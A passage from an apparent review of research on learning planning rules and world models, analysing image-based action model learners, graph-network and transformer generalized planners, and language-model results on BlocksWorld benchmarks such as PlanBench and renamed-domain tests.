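In all three domains, the learned rules reproduce every recorded transition. Ajith and Chamzas then sampled 200 pairs of start and goal images for each length of shortest plan and carried out the resulting plans in the true graph. Every plan worked in BlocksWorld and with the photographs. In the simulated table-setting domain, success fell as the plans got longer.

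The BlocksWorld result is the least impressive of the three. No two states are more than six actions apart, and the data include each of the 36 transitions about 140 times on average. An older method that groups similar images and searches the resulting graph, without learning any preconditions or effects, also solved this domain. The photographs give better evidence that the rules are useful. The encoder split their 71 true states into 111 nodes, and searching that graph solved 93.5% of the problems. The solver merged the duplicates, and planning with the rules solved every problem.

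Even when it received the action numbers, LatPlan's best version distinguished only 13 of the 16 states in the same BlocksWorld images and solved 67 of 600 problems. Running STRIPS-WM's solver on those 13 states raised the number of solved problems to 113, but better rules could not restore the distinctions that the image encoder had lost. LatPlan's much better result in its own paper came from a different BlocksWorld with distinguishable blocks, so this comparison may not carry over to other image sets.

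### When the learner knows the predicates

ROSAME's image version starts with far more information. It is given, for instance, that "on" and "stack" each take two blocks. One network estimates the probability that each atom is true in each image. For each type of action, a separate network estimates whether each candidate atom is absent from the rule, an add effect, a precondition, or a precondition that the action also deletes.

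Suppose s is the estimated probability that an atom is true before an action, and add and del are the probabilities that the action adds or deletes it. The predicted probability afterwards is

s′ = s(1 − del) + (1 − s)add.

If the network gives clear(B) a 90% probability before stack(A, B), and a 95% probability that stacking deletes it, the predicted probability of clear(B) afterwards is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. If the network then gives clear(B) a 60% probability from the next image, training adjusts both the reading of the images and the rule until they agree. Training also uses the atoms of the final state, because without them the two could agree perfectly by reading every image as empty and learning that no action does anything. Another training term favours including preconditions, because the traces contain no failed actions.

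Xi, Gould and Thiébaux (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces*, removed the action names and instead supplied the atoms of the first and last states. A network had to predict each action, and it often got stuck, for example by confusing pick-up(A) with unstack(A, B), which differ only in where the block was before. During training, the researchers therefore regularly took three or four traces and used an exact solver to find the logically consistent explanation closest to the network's predictions. They then used that explanation as training labels.

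The learned rules had no errors in any of the six test sets, apart from differences in the names of actions and arguments. In the two BlocksWorld sets, the network identified only 85% and 89% of the individual actions correctly, but the rules can still be correct because every occurrence of an action contributes to the same lifted rule. The BlocksWorld traces were short, with three actions and four states each, and the learner received two of those states as atoms and only the other two as images.

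### Checking atoms that have no names

When the predicates are given, a researcher can compare the learned rules with the true ones line by line. This is impossible for b0 to b8, even after renaming, because b2 corresponds to no atom in the true rules.

The learned graph of states and transitions can still be compared with the true one. If both graphs label their arrows with the same actions, the comparison starts by pairing a learned state with the true state it represents. Following the same action from both states gives the next pair, and so on. The graphs match if paired states always allow the same actions and no state is paired with two others. STRIPS-WM's BlocksWorld rules pass this test: of the 288 combinations of a state and an action, they allow exactly the 36 that are possible, and each leads to the right state. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning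 and Acting* (2025) requires a match during learning, searching for the simplest PDDL domain whose graph has the same structure as one built from demonstrations. The comparison is much harder for LatPlan because its 2,366 actions share no labels with the real moves.

*Learning Discrete Abstractions for Visual Rearrangement Tasks Using Vision-Guided Graph Coloring* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2025) scores imperfect matches by the share of learned transitions that are correct and the share of true transitions that the learned graph contains. In the three-block domain, Ajith and Chamzas's earlier method scored 78% and 68% after 200 transitions, yet the graph contained at least one valid plan for every pair of states they tested. Both scores can also be too high. When a node merges several true states, a transition from it counts as correct if it is correct for any one of them. A graph with just two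 nodes, one for an empty gripper and one for a full gripper, would score 100% on both measures and be useless for planning. Their method avoids this problem by allowing at most one action to lead from any node to any other, but the problem can't be detected from the scores alone.

The comparison is also limited by the true graph, which for the table-setting domains covers only the part of the domain that appears in the data. If each place holds one object, five objects and seven places allow 6,720 states, and the simulated data contain 101 of them. In one example, the learned model returned a plan with 20 actions, the shortest route in the true graph. On the real table, four actions would be enough: put the peach in place 4, pick up the soup can, put it in place 2, and pick up the mug. The plan still counts as perfect because the data never showed the soup can in the gripper with the other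 objects in the required places, so neither the learned graph nor the true graph contains the shortcut.

The published numbers imply that the learned rules wrongly forbid at least 88 valid combinations of a state and an action. Every state allows at least three actions, because an empty gripper can lift any of the five objects and a full one can use any of the three free places. At least 303 of the 7,070 combinations across the 101 states are therefore valid. At most 206 occur in the simulated data, and the learned rules allow nine more, so they allow at most 215.

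Running the plans tests the whole system, including how well it reads new images, but only along the routes that the planner chooses. If the rules wrongly forbid an action, the test misses the error as long as a longer route exists. A failed plan does not show whether the fault lies in the rules, the atoms or the reading of an image. Checking LatPlan's plans also requires writing a program for each domain to judge the decoded pictures. On a sliding puzzle made from a photograph, one planner returned plans for all 40 problems, but eight of them failed this check.

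### Small, clean pictures

All these experiments use images that make the state easy to see. In Ajith and Chamzas's earlier BlocksWorld, a fixed simulated camera captures identical blocks in three fixed columns. In the 2026 study, reading a BlocksWorld image means choosing among 16 arrangements, each of which appears many times in the training data. The images for ROSAME are either handwritten digits and letters arranged in a grid or simple computer drawings. The piles of blocks can be in different positions on the table, but five blocks have only 866 states.

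Asai and colleagues rendered blocks with realistic reflections, then removed the small random shifts in position and shrank the pictures. They calculate 4! × 5⁴ = 15,000 arrangements, but this counts many of them more than once. There are 1,680 ways to arrange four distinct blocks in towers at five fixed places, so their 40,000 images would show each arrangement about 24 times. When they added random noise to the start and goal images, the number of valid plans fell from 34 to 24.

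STRIPS-WM showed a different weakness in a physics simulation of a robot arm. When the objects were in their proper places, the classifier read the atoms correctly in 99.7% of images, even with the camera shifted by up to 15 millimetres. But the gripper sometimes dropped an object between two places. None of the learned atoms could describe that state, and the system never recovered from it.

Most of these methods also assume that an image shows everything relevant. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) instead learns lifted rules from images that leave part of the state undetermined, for example because one object hides another.

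## Problems with more objects than the training set

The 18 rules that STRIPS-WM learned from images describe three blocks in three columns, and none of them applies to a fourth block. ROSAME's rules contain variables, so they apply unchanged to 50 blocks. Both sets of rules are correct for three blocks, so a test needs more blocks to distinguish them. Such a test also exposes networks that have learned each grounded action separately, because what they learned doesn't apply to the added blocks.

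Testing on larger problems also prevents a network from succeeding by memorising states. Instances with four, six and seven blocks have 73,172 states between them, few enough for a network to see all of them in training, while instances with 17 blocks have about 4.9 × 10¹⁶. Test problems of the same size as the training problems often repeat them. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp, 2025) examined the training and test data for PlanGPT, a transformer that learned to write plans from 63,000 problems per domain. In VisitAll, a domain where an agent has to visit every cell of a grid, 1,931 of the 6,231 test problems were also in the training set, as were 2,418 of the 2,419 different starting states in the test problems.

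A problem with more objects than the training set tests two abilities at once, knowing which actions are legal and choosing the ones that lead to the goal. The language model that Emami and colleagues trained on random walks reached no goals in problems with six to ten blocks, although more than half of its plans were legal. A learner can therefore know the rules and still score low. If a program supplies the rules during the test, a learner can also score high without knowing them.

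### Names and positions

PlanGPT reads a problem as a sequence of tokens for predicates and objects. Block names are arbitrary, so a problem with eight blocks can be written in 40,320 ways using the same eight names, and the network has to learn from examples that these versions are equivalent. It also learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence. A larger problem has a longer description and a longer plan, so it uses positions that did not occur in training.

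A model can also rely on information in object names. In PlanGPT's VisitAll data, each cell's name contains its coordinates. When Fritzsche and colleagues replaced these names with random ones, the published model's success rate fell from 93.8% to 0%, although the atoms still specified which cells were neighbours. In BlocksWorld, where names carry no meaning, renaming made almost no difference.

Their own network, SymT, represents each atom as one vector and has no position encodings. During training it reads every problem twice, with different object names, and is penalized for processing the two versions differently. The names come from a list longer than any training problem needs, so a network trained on seven blocks often sees the name "block 9", though it never sees nine blocks in one problem. SymT cannot solve problems with more objects than the list has names.

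For BlocksWorld, Fritzsche and colleagues used only nine training instances, with four, six or seven blocks and a single tower as the goal, but trained the network on states from the whole state space of each. The test problems had five, eight, or nine to 17 blocks.

### Predicting the next state

Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026), in *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*, a paper at the ICAPS planning conference, used the same problems to test models that predict the next state instead of actions. They argue that networks that output actions lose track of the state. They trained their models on one plan per instance, including every state along it. A shortest plan for seven blocks has at most 28 actions, so nine such plans contain at most 252 state changes.

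The models need a description of the state whose length doesn't depend on the number of blocks. Gupta and colleagues obtain one by turning the state and goal into a graph. Each block is a node, and so is each atom that is true or belongs to the goal. Labeled edges connect each atom to the blocks it mentions and show the order of those blocks. The initial state and goal of the Sussman anomaly give 11 nodes: three blocks, six true atoms and two goal atoms that are not yet true.

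The Weisfeiler–Leman algorithm, a 1968 method for comparing graphs, then gives each node a colour. At first, the colour depends only on whether the node is a block or an atom, which predicate the atom has, and whether the atom is a goal. In each round, every node gets a new colour based on its own colour and its neighbours' colours. The three blocks start with the same colour but differ after one round, because A has a block on it, C is on a block, and B is on the table with nothing on it.

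After two rounds, the method counts the nodes of each colour. The BlocksWorld training data contain 172 colours, so a state of any size becomes a list of 172 numbers. Renaming the blocks doesn't change the list, and colours that first appear in larger problems are not counted.

For comparison, the researchers also used a fixed-slot encoding with one number per block: 0 if the block is on the table, −1 if the gripper is holding it, and j if it is on block j. With A and D on the table, B on A and C in the gripper, the numbers are 0, 1, −1, 0. The list has room for the largest test problem, but in training every slot after the seventh contains a filler value.

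They trained LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that keep a memory of earlier steps, and XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees, on each encoding. The XGBoost models were given only the current state and the goal. Each model predicted either the complete next list or the change from the current one.

The table shows the share of larger problems that each method solved. For PlanGPT, SymT and the fixed-slot models, it gives the best result of several versions.

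| Test problems | PlanGPT | Plansformer | SymT | Graph, LSTM, next state | Graph, LSTM, change | Graph, trees, next state | Graph, trees, change | Fixed slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld, 9–17 blocks | .00 | .10 | .13 | .10 | .15 | .25 | .50 | .00 |
| Gripper, 12–42 balls | .00 | .00 | .79 | .42 | .25 | .00 | .00 | .04 |
| VisitAll, 24–121 cells | .02 | .00 | .64 | .72 | .62 | .15 | 1.00 | .16 |
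| Logistics, 7–15 goals | .00 | .00 | .00 | .00 | .00 | .00 | .00 | .00 |

Plansformer is a language model fine-tuned on plans, and its training covered only BlocksWorld of these four domains. The paper reports Plansformer's BlocksWorld score as 0.00 in the text but 0.10 in the table.

The best graph-based model solved 10 of the 20 BlocksWorld problems, compared with two or three for SymT. It is also much smaller than the transformers. For BlocksWorld, the LSTM has about 1.3 million parameters, SymT has 16 million and PlanGPT has 117 million. Predicting the change in state helped the decision trees in both BlocksWorld and VisitAll. A BlocksWorld action changes only four or five atoms, regardless of the number of blocks, so the changes in large problems are more like those in small problems than the whole states are.

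Some of the comparisons are weaker evidence about the effect of problem size than they appear. The fixed-slot models solved no BlocksWorld problems with eight blocks and at most 11% of those with five, so they were already failing before the problems outgrew the training set. VisitAll provides better evidence, because the fixed-slot trees that predict changes solved 95% of its problems within the training range and 16% of the larger ones. PlanGPT's zeros come from a version that Fritzsche and colleagues retrained on their few instances, and it solved only 56% of five-block problems. The BlocksWorld average covers nine sizes, so it doesn't show the size at which success ends.

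The classical planner Fast Downward, which Gupta and colleagues describe as an upper bound, solved 60% of the larger BlocksWorld problems and 13% of the larger Gripper problems. These figures are low because the planner had to find a shortest plan within 60 seconds. The learned models could use a plan of any length, and moving every block to the table before building the tower would solve all 20 BlocksWorld problems.

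### The true rules choose the legal moves

A transition model normally takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The one in this study takes a state and a goal instead of an action. Its training examples come from a planner's solutions, so it learns which state a good plan would visit next. It cannot predict what would happen if the gripper stacked A on B.

At every step, a program uses the true rules to list all the legal next states, computes the graph features of each, and selects the state closest to the model's prediction. The rules also supply the exact state for the following step. With 17 blocks, there are 578 grounded actions and at most 17 legal ones, so the rules remove at least 97% of the options before the prediction is used. At the start of the Sussman anomaly, the model only has to choose between lifting C and lifting B. Even if it predicted an impossible state,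 with one block in two places, the program would still carry out one of those two moves.

The success rate therefore measures how well the system chooses among legal moves. The system cannot produce an illegal action or a false plan, however wrong its predictions are. If someone limited the table to five positions and changed the rule file to match, the system would follow the new limit without retraining, because the limit would be in the file and not in the network. In an extended version of the paper, Gupta and colleagues credit the results to "learning domain physics", but their experiments don't test this. A direct test would give a model a state and an action, including illegal ones, and compare its output with the true result.

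Fritzsche and colleagues' experiments show how much help from the true rules can matter. They ran the same network, SymT, in three ways. In the first, it writes the whole plan alone. In the second, the rules block any token that would lead to an illegal action. In the third, the rules also compute the new state after each action, and the network starts again from that state.

| Larger problems in | SymT alone | Illegal actions blocked | Illegal actions blocked and state updated |
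|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | .07 | .13 | .00 |
| Gripper | .00 | .15 | .79 |
| VisitAll | .00 | .15 | .64 |
| Logistics | .00 | .00 | .00 |

In Gripper, the network solved no problems alone and 79% of them when it received the correct state after every action. It had learned to choose good moves but could not keep track of the balls over a long plan. Only the first column tests whether the network itself has learned the rules, and its best entry is 0.07. In BlocksWorld, by contrast, updating the state reduced success to zero, possibly because a network that chooses moves from the current state alone will loop forever once it returns to an earlier state.

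The study's other conclusions also concern choosing moves. Gupta and colleagues infer from the Gripper results that some domains require memory of earlier steps, because the LSTM solved 42% of the larger problems and the trees solved none. But Fritzsche and colleagues give an optimal strategy for Gripper that depends only on the current state: fill both grippers in the first room, empty them in the second, and return. The trees also failed on problems with three to seven balls, which is within the training range, so those failures were not due to size.

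### General policies

Planning researchers call the problem these systems address generalized planning. *Learning General Representations to Act and Plan* (Geffner and Bonet, 2026) describes it as finding one policy or strategy that solves many instances of the same domain. *A Comparison of Sampling Strategies for Learning Policies* (Musayev, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a problem of classifying the transitions between states in tasks of any size.

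Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, give a simple example. The goal is to clear one block, x. Let n be the number of blocks above x, and let H be true if the gripper is holding a block. Two rules are enough:

- If H is false and n is above 0, choose an action that makes H true and reduces n.
- If H is true, choose an action that makes H false and leaves n unchanged.

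The policy for clearing block x lifts the top block off the stack, puts it anywhere except back above x, and repeats. With n blocks above x and an empty gripper, this takes 2n − 1 actions, since lifting the last block already clears x. The same two rules work for any number of blocks. But they contain no preconditions or delete effects, so a learner could have this policy and still be unable to judge whether an action is legal.

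Ståhlberg and colleagues trained graph neural networks to estimate the length of the shortest plan from each state. Every object has a vector of 32 numbers. In each of 30 rounds, every true atom sends a message to the objects it mentions, and each object updates its vector. Atoms with the same predicate share weights, so the network accepts any number of objects. To act, the system lists the possible next states and moves to the one with the lowest estimate.

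The BlocksWorld training instances had two to nine blocks, and the test instances had 12 to 17. The networks found a shortest plan for all 22 test problems, 11 that required clearing a block and 11 that required putting one block on another. These goals are easier than the complete towers in the ICAPS study, for which finding a shortest plan is NP-hard. The graph features in that study also capture relations over shorter distances. After two rounds, the colour of on(A, B) reflects which other atoms mention A or B, but nothing further down the stack. Whether a block is in its final position depends on everything beneath it, which may be one reason why the best model solved only half of the problems.

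### What graph networks cannot express

Ståhlberg and colleagues' best networks solved all 306 test problems across their domains, 300 of them with a shortest plan. The other six were all in Rovers, where vehicles with different abilities collect samples. The researchers had predicted this difficulty from theory.

A standard graph network can compute only properties that can be expressed in a logic whose formulas can count objects but have only two variables, which they can reuse. This logic can express "a block that is two steps below a clear block", because a formula can follow a stack downwards and reuse the variable for each block it has passed. In Rovers, every vehicle has its own map, so each step of a route involves the vehicle, the place it leaves and the place it reaches. Two variables are not enough to keep track of the vehicle while following the route.

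To check this explanation, the researchers designed a domain in which robot vacuum cleaners have to reach a dirty spot. When all the robots shared one map, the network solved all 20 test problems optimally. When each robot had its own map, the network solved only one, or four if the number of robots was limited to five.

Adding information to the state can get around the limit. In *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022) added atoms that combine existing relations, such as whether one object is connected to another by a chain of any length. This let graph networks solve domains they couldn't solve before. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (2024) describes a network that attaches vectors to groups of objects instead of single ones. The 2022 study also found that methods that aim for shortest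 plans don't always learn policies that generalise, because the two aims conflict in domains where finding shortest plans is NP-hard.

There are two proposed explanations for why every method failed on the larger Logistics problems. Gupta and colleagues blame the long chains of dependence between trucks, airplanes and packages, which they think prediction one step ahead cannot capture. Fritzsche and colleagues point to the known expressive limits of graph networks. The graph features in the ICAPS study have the same limits, so its results don't show which explanation is right. Ståhlberg and colleagues' networks did solve larger Logistics problems, but only when the goal was a single atom.

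### Learning from search

Aichmüller and colleagues start without example plans. Their system searches a training problem, guided by a graph network's estimate of how good each action is. The network then trains on the plans and dead ends the search finds, so it guides the next search better.

The network was trained on BlocksWorld instances with at most 29 blocks. It solved all 90 test instances, the largest with 488 blocks, by always taking the action with the highest score. Its plans averaged 444 steps. LAMA, a strong classical planner, solved 61% of the same instances. When Aichmüller and colleagues used the network to guide a search at test time, success fell to 79%. Large problems have so many possible actions that the search often reached its limit. A search also has to compare states that are far apart in the search, and the network was worse at this than at ranking the actions in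 one state.

The network's limited expressiveness was a problem again in Rovers and Satellite, where it solved 24% and 61% of the problems without search, while LAMA solved 79% and 100%. Size-independent networks can also do worse than ordinary fixed-size networks when every problem is the same size. On a sliding puzzle with 24 tiles, this system never found a solution during training, while two earlier methods with fixed-size networks solved all 1,000 test problems.

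The 488-block result is the largest jump in size in any of these studies, and far exceeds solving ten out of 20 problems with up to 17 blocks. But it is no better as evidence of learned rules, because the network's input includes a node for each legal action in the current state, and that list is generated using the true rules. Aichmüller and colleagues state that their method is for cases where the transition model is already known.

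## Plans and rules written by general-purpose language models

The network that rearranged 488 blocks relied on a program to list its legal actions at every step. A general-purpose language model that writes a whole plan in one answer has no such program, so it has to work out which actions are legal.

In some studies, researchers give a language model the rules of a domain and ask it to write a plan. In others, they describe the domain in ordinary words and ask the model to write the preconditions and effects of each action. Good results on either task can look like evidence of a world model, but the tasks require different abilities. A model can plan well with unfamiliar rules if it applies them correctly over many steps. A model could also write the BlocksWorld rules from memory but be unable to apply them to a stack of five blocks.

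### PlanBench and Mystery BlocksWorld

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests language models on eight kinds of task, such as writing a plan, finding an optimal one, checking whether a given plan works and replanning after an unexpected change. The researchers have since tested newer models mainly on plan writing, using 600 BlocksWorld problems with three to five blocks. The shortest plans for these problems have 2 to 16 actions.

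The prompt gives the rules in English, such as "I can only pick up or unstack one block at a time". It also states that a block is clear only if nothing is on top of it and it is not being held. The prompt therefore includes the odd delete effect discussed in the first section, by which a lifted block stops being clear. A program translates the model's answer into PDDL, and VAL checks the resulting plan.

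In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the 600 problems after seeing one worked example. Fifty people each tried one of the problems, and 39 solved theirs. The researchers then gave the actions and atoms misleading names, as McDermott had done in 1998, so that, for example, "pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast" and "on the table" became "planet". This version, Mystery BlocksWorld, has the same states and plans as the original, but GPT-4 solved only 4.3% of the problems.

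| Model and prompt | Usual names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one worked example | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| o1-preview, no examples | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

The researchers concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from matching familiar patterns. On 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed, they gave it VAL's error messages for up to 15 rounds. It solved 41 of them with the usual names, but only 5 of 50 with misleading names. In a later test, the prompt included a key for translating the misleading names back into the usual ones, and GPT-4 still solved only 10%.

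The second row of the table comes from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), which tested OpenAI's o1-preview within a week of its release. OpenAI had trained this model to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. It solved nearly all of the original test problems. Its scores with changed names were far above those of any earlier model but well below its score with the usual names. On 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions, it solved only 23.6%, mostly those with plans under 28 actions.

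Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced names in stages to see whether performance falls gradually or collapses. They gave the older model Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 small BlocksWorld problems five times, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the predicate and action names replaced by meaningless ones. It solved 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40% of them, so it could still solve some problems without any meaningful names. With only 40 problems, the rise at the end is too small to be meaningful, but the overall decline is clear. Part of the decline may come from vocabulary slips, because a plan also failed if it used an action name that was not in the renamed rules.

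### 360 new problems

PlanBench's problems are tiny by the standards of the planning competitions. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which they updated with newer models in 2026. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, similar in size to those in the 2023 competition's learning track. The BlocksWorld problems have 5 to 477 blocks, and the longest plan found by the classical planner LAMA has 1,194 actions.

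Each model received the PDDL files for the domain and the problem, one solved example each from Gripper and Logistics, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each problem and no tools. VAL checked the plans. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem. To test the effect of names, the researchers also replaced every action, predicate and object name with a random string.

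The table shows results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of the three planners. Of the domains not yet introduced, Floortile involves robots painting floor tiles, Miconic an elevator, Spanner collecting spanners to tighten nuts, and Transport delivering packages by road.

| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed |
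|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total** | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the planner overall, but it did better in only four of the eight domains. Its lead comes entirely from Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few steps for each child or nut. In the other six domains together, the planner solved 181 problems and Gemini 156. The planner also runs on a single processor core, while the language models need large clusters of specialised chips.

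Newer models still solve far more problems than older ones. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems and GPT-4.1 solved 20. The newer models also depend less on names. After renaming, DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025, solved 41% fewer problems, and its BlocksWorld score fell from 19 to 3. GPT-5 solved 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. Gemini partly made up for the missing names by writing much more reasoning on the renamed problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

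### Recognising a domain in disguise

Because the problems were new, no model can have memorised their solutions. But a model may still remember how to solve BlocksWorld problems in general, even when the names are random. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning, which Google makes visible to users, and found that the model often identified the original domain from the structure of the renamed rules. It consistently identified Sokoban, Transport, BlocksWorld and Floortile in this way, but it did not once identify Rovers, Spanner, Miconic or Childsnack.

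When the problems were renamed, Gemini solved seven fewer in the four domains that it recognised (97, down from 104) and seven fewer in the four that it didn't (134, down from 141). If its success with renamed problems depended on recognising the domain, its score should have fallen more in the domains that it didn't recognise. The equal losses are the best available evidence against the suspicion that language models plan only by recalling familiar domains.

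The reply has some weaknesses. Each model had one attempt per problem, so differences of a few problems can be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport problems after the renaming, and its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved four more BlocksWorld problems. A model may also use a remembered strategy without naming the domain in its reasoning. And most of the 134 problems come from Childsnack, Miconic and Spanner, where repeating a simple procedure for each child, passenger or nut is largely enough. In Rovers, the remaining unrecognised domain, Gemini solved about half as many problems as the planner even with the usual names.

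### Newer models

Stronger models have come out since that comparison. On the planning tasks in *MindTopo* (2026), a set of topology puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.2%. The finding that language models rival planners therefore probably understates what the best current models can do.

Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, tested seven models on a 4×4 sliding-tile puzzle with up to three fixed cells. The prompt explained the rules, and the model had to write the complete list of moves in one answer without tools. Each model made three attempts at 320 boards whose shortest solutions had 10 to 40 moves.

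Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved every board in every attempt. They also solved all 80 harder boards, which had shortest solutions of 50 or 60 moves. Astra's solutions to these averaged about 126 moves, so it tracked the tiles over a long sequence without a fatal error. Although the models were prompted to find a shortest solution, on the easier boards Astra did so in only 27% of attempts, Fable 5 in 24% and Opus 5.5 in 10%.

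The final state matters more here than the legality of the moves. A move is legal if the empty space stays on the board and out of the fixed cells, so a model can write a legal sequence by tracking only the empty space. To reach the goal, it has to know where all the tiles are. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the weaker models, wrote legal sequences in 96.6% of attempts, but only 58% of those sequences ended at the goal.

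Cheng and Ling built the boards so that at least one shortest solution brings a tile closer to its final place with every move. This makes them easier in one respect than many sliding puzzles, in which the solver first has to move tiles away from their places.

### How much a valid plan reveals

Success with supplied rules is evidence that a model can follow and simulate rules, but not that it has learned how the domain works, because the prompt contains that information. Domains also vary in how much simulation a plan requires.

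According to Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini often used the simple BlocksWorld recipe described earlier, unstacking everything and then rebuilding. A model can write such a plan from the starting and goal stacks, without tracking the state in between. A BlocksWorld plan with 1,000 actions can therefore be weaker evidence of state tracking than a much shorter Sokoban plan, in which each push may block a later one.

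Problems that have no solution are a better test in this respect. Every BlocksWorld arrangement can be turned into any other, so a goal is impossible only if no legal state satisfies it, for example because it requires block A to be on both B and C. The rules imply that no block can be in two places at once, but this is not one of their 27 entries, so a model has to work it out from what the actions do.

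Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 PlanBench problems unsolvable by adding one atom to each goal. They supplied the rules in PDDL so that the model could not count A as "on" B when C was between them. o1-preview called 27% of these problems unsolvable, wrote a full plan for another 54%, and gave an empty answer for the rest. When random strings replaced the names, it recognised 16% of the unsolvable problems and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones unsolvable.

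Some 2026 results are similar, although they include older models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote 50 tasks, ten of them unsolvable, in five domains. The models read the rules in plain English, and a hidden PDDL version determined whether each action was legal. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks, but the systems recognised unsolvable tasks less than 10% of the time. Prompts that made the models criticise or revise their drafts used 5 to 22 times as much text and brought no clear gain.

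In a second version of the experiment, the model carried out its actions one at a time and could look at the current state at any time. An illegal action ended the attempt. No system solved more than 40% of the solvable tasks, although this version should be no harder, because a model could write the same plan as before and then carry it out. Illegal actions caused most of the failures. The models had the rules and could have checked whether an action's preconditions held, but they looked at the state far less often than they changed it.

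### Writing rules from a description

Planning tests cannot show whether a model could have worked out the rules for itself. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *TEXT2WORLD*. They selected 103 domains from 1,801 public PDDL files and had computer science graduates describe each one in words. Each description gives the domain's purpose, the meaning of each predicate and roughly what each action does, such as moving a robot from one place to another. It deliberately omits the preconditions and effects, which the model has to supply in a PDDL file.

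Hu and colleagues checked whether each file was valid PDDL and compared its contents with the original entry by entry. They gave preconditions and effects separate F1 scores. The models could also try up to three times to correct a file after seeing a syntax checker's error messages. The table gives the scores before and after these corrections.

| Model | Valid files | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) |
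|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% → 89% | 58 → 65 | 59 → 67 |
| GPT-4o | 60% → 75% | 49 → 56 | 48 → 57 |
| o3-mini | 55% → 84% | 37 → 50 | 39 → 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% → 64% | 37 → 44 | 38 → 45 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the 16 models, all of which are now old. The scores understate how accurate the models' rules were, because an invalid file apparently counts as zero. DeepSeek-R1's valid files must have averaged an F1 of about 80 before corrections, for both preconditions and effects. Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet two example domains first raised its precondition score from 37 to 66, but nearly all of the gain came from more valid files. Its average on valid files rose only from about 82 to 84.

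The most common substantive errors were missing preconditions and effects, which can lead to invalid plans, but some apparent errors were harmless differences in wording. The models did better when the description spelled out the preconditions and effects, so part of their difficulty was in inferring the rules, not just writing PDDL.

Some rules cannot be inferred from such descriptions. A description of the gripper picking up a block from the table is consistent with both a rule that deletes clear(x) and one that doesn't. A model that writes the delete effect is probably reproducing the standard file from its training data, and entry-by-entry scoring gives it credit for that.

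### Knowing the rules from textbooks

BlocksWorld is a poor test of whether a model can infer rules, because textbooks, lecture notes and the competition files have printed its rules for decades. A model that writes all 27 entries correctly may have seen them in training. Hu and colleagues used BlocksWorld only as one of the two example domains, so their main results don't cover it.

They also measured how much of their benchmark GPT-4 had memorised. They gave it the first 20 tokens of each domain file, asked it to complete the file, and counted how many short passages nearly matched the original. The rate was 4%, compared with 47% for domains that earlier studies had used. This check detects text that a model can reproduce almost word for word. It would not detect rules that a model can guess because it has seen similar ones elsewhere. For example, a model that had seen hundreds of other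 domains in which a robot moves between places could guess that the robot must start in the place it leaves. It would not need to recall the particular file or discover an unfamiliar rule.

Gemini's results on the four domains it failed to recognise don't resolve this doubt, because Gemini received the complete rules for Childsnack and Rovers under random names and only had to apply them. The experiment is good evidence that a model can use rules whose names mean nothing to it, but it doesn't show whether the model could have worked those rules out. SIFT, the algorithm that learned the BlocksWorld rules from action sequences, had no meaningful names or textbooks to draw on, so its success is much clearer evidence of learning rules from data.

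### Leaving the search to a planner

Instead of writing a plan, a language model can write PDDL and let a classical planner find the plan. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 200 BlocksWorld problems with 5 to 100 blocks, described in English. When Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and an older Qwen model planned directly, each solved at most 20% of the 30-block problems. When they wrote PDDL, Gemini 3 Flash still solved every problem at 100 blocks, while the Qwen model stayed above 70% up to 80 blocks and fell to 30% at 100. The Qwen model also reached 100% when it translated one sentence at a time.

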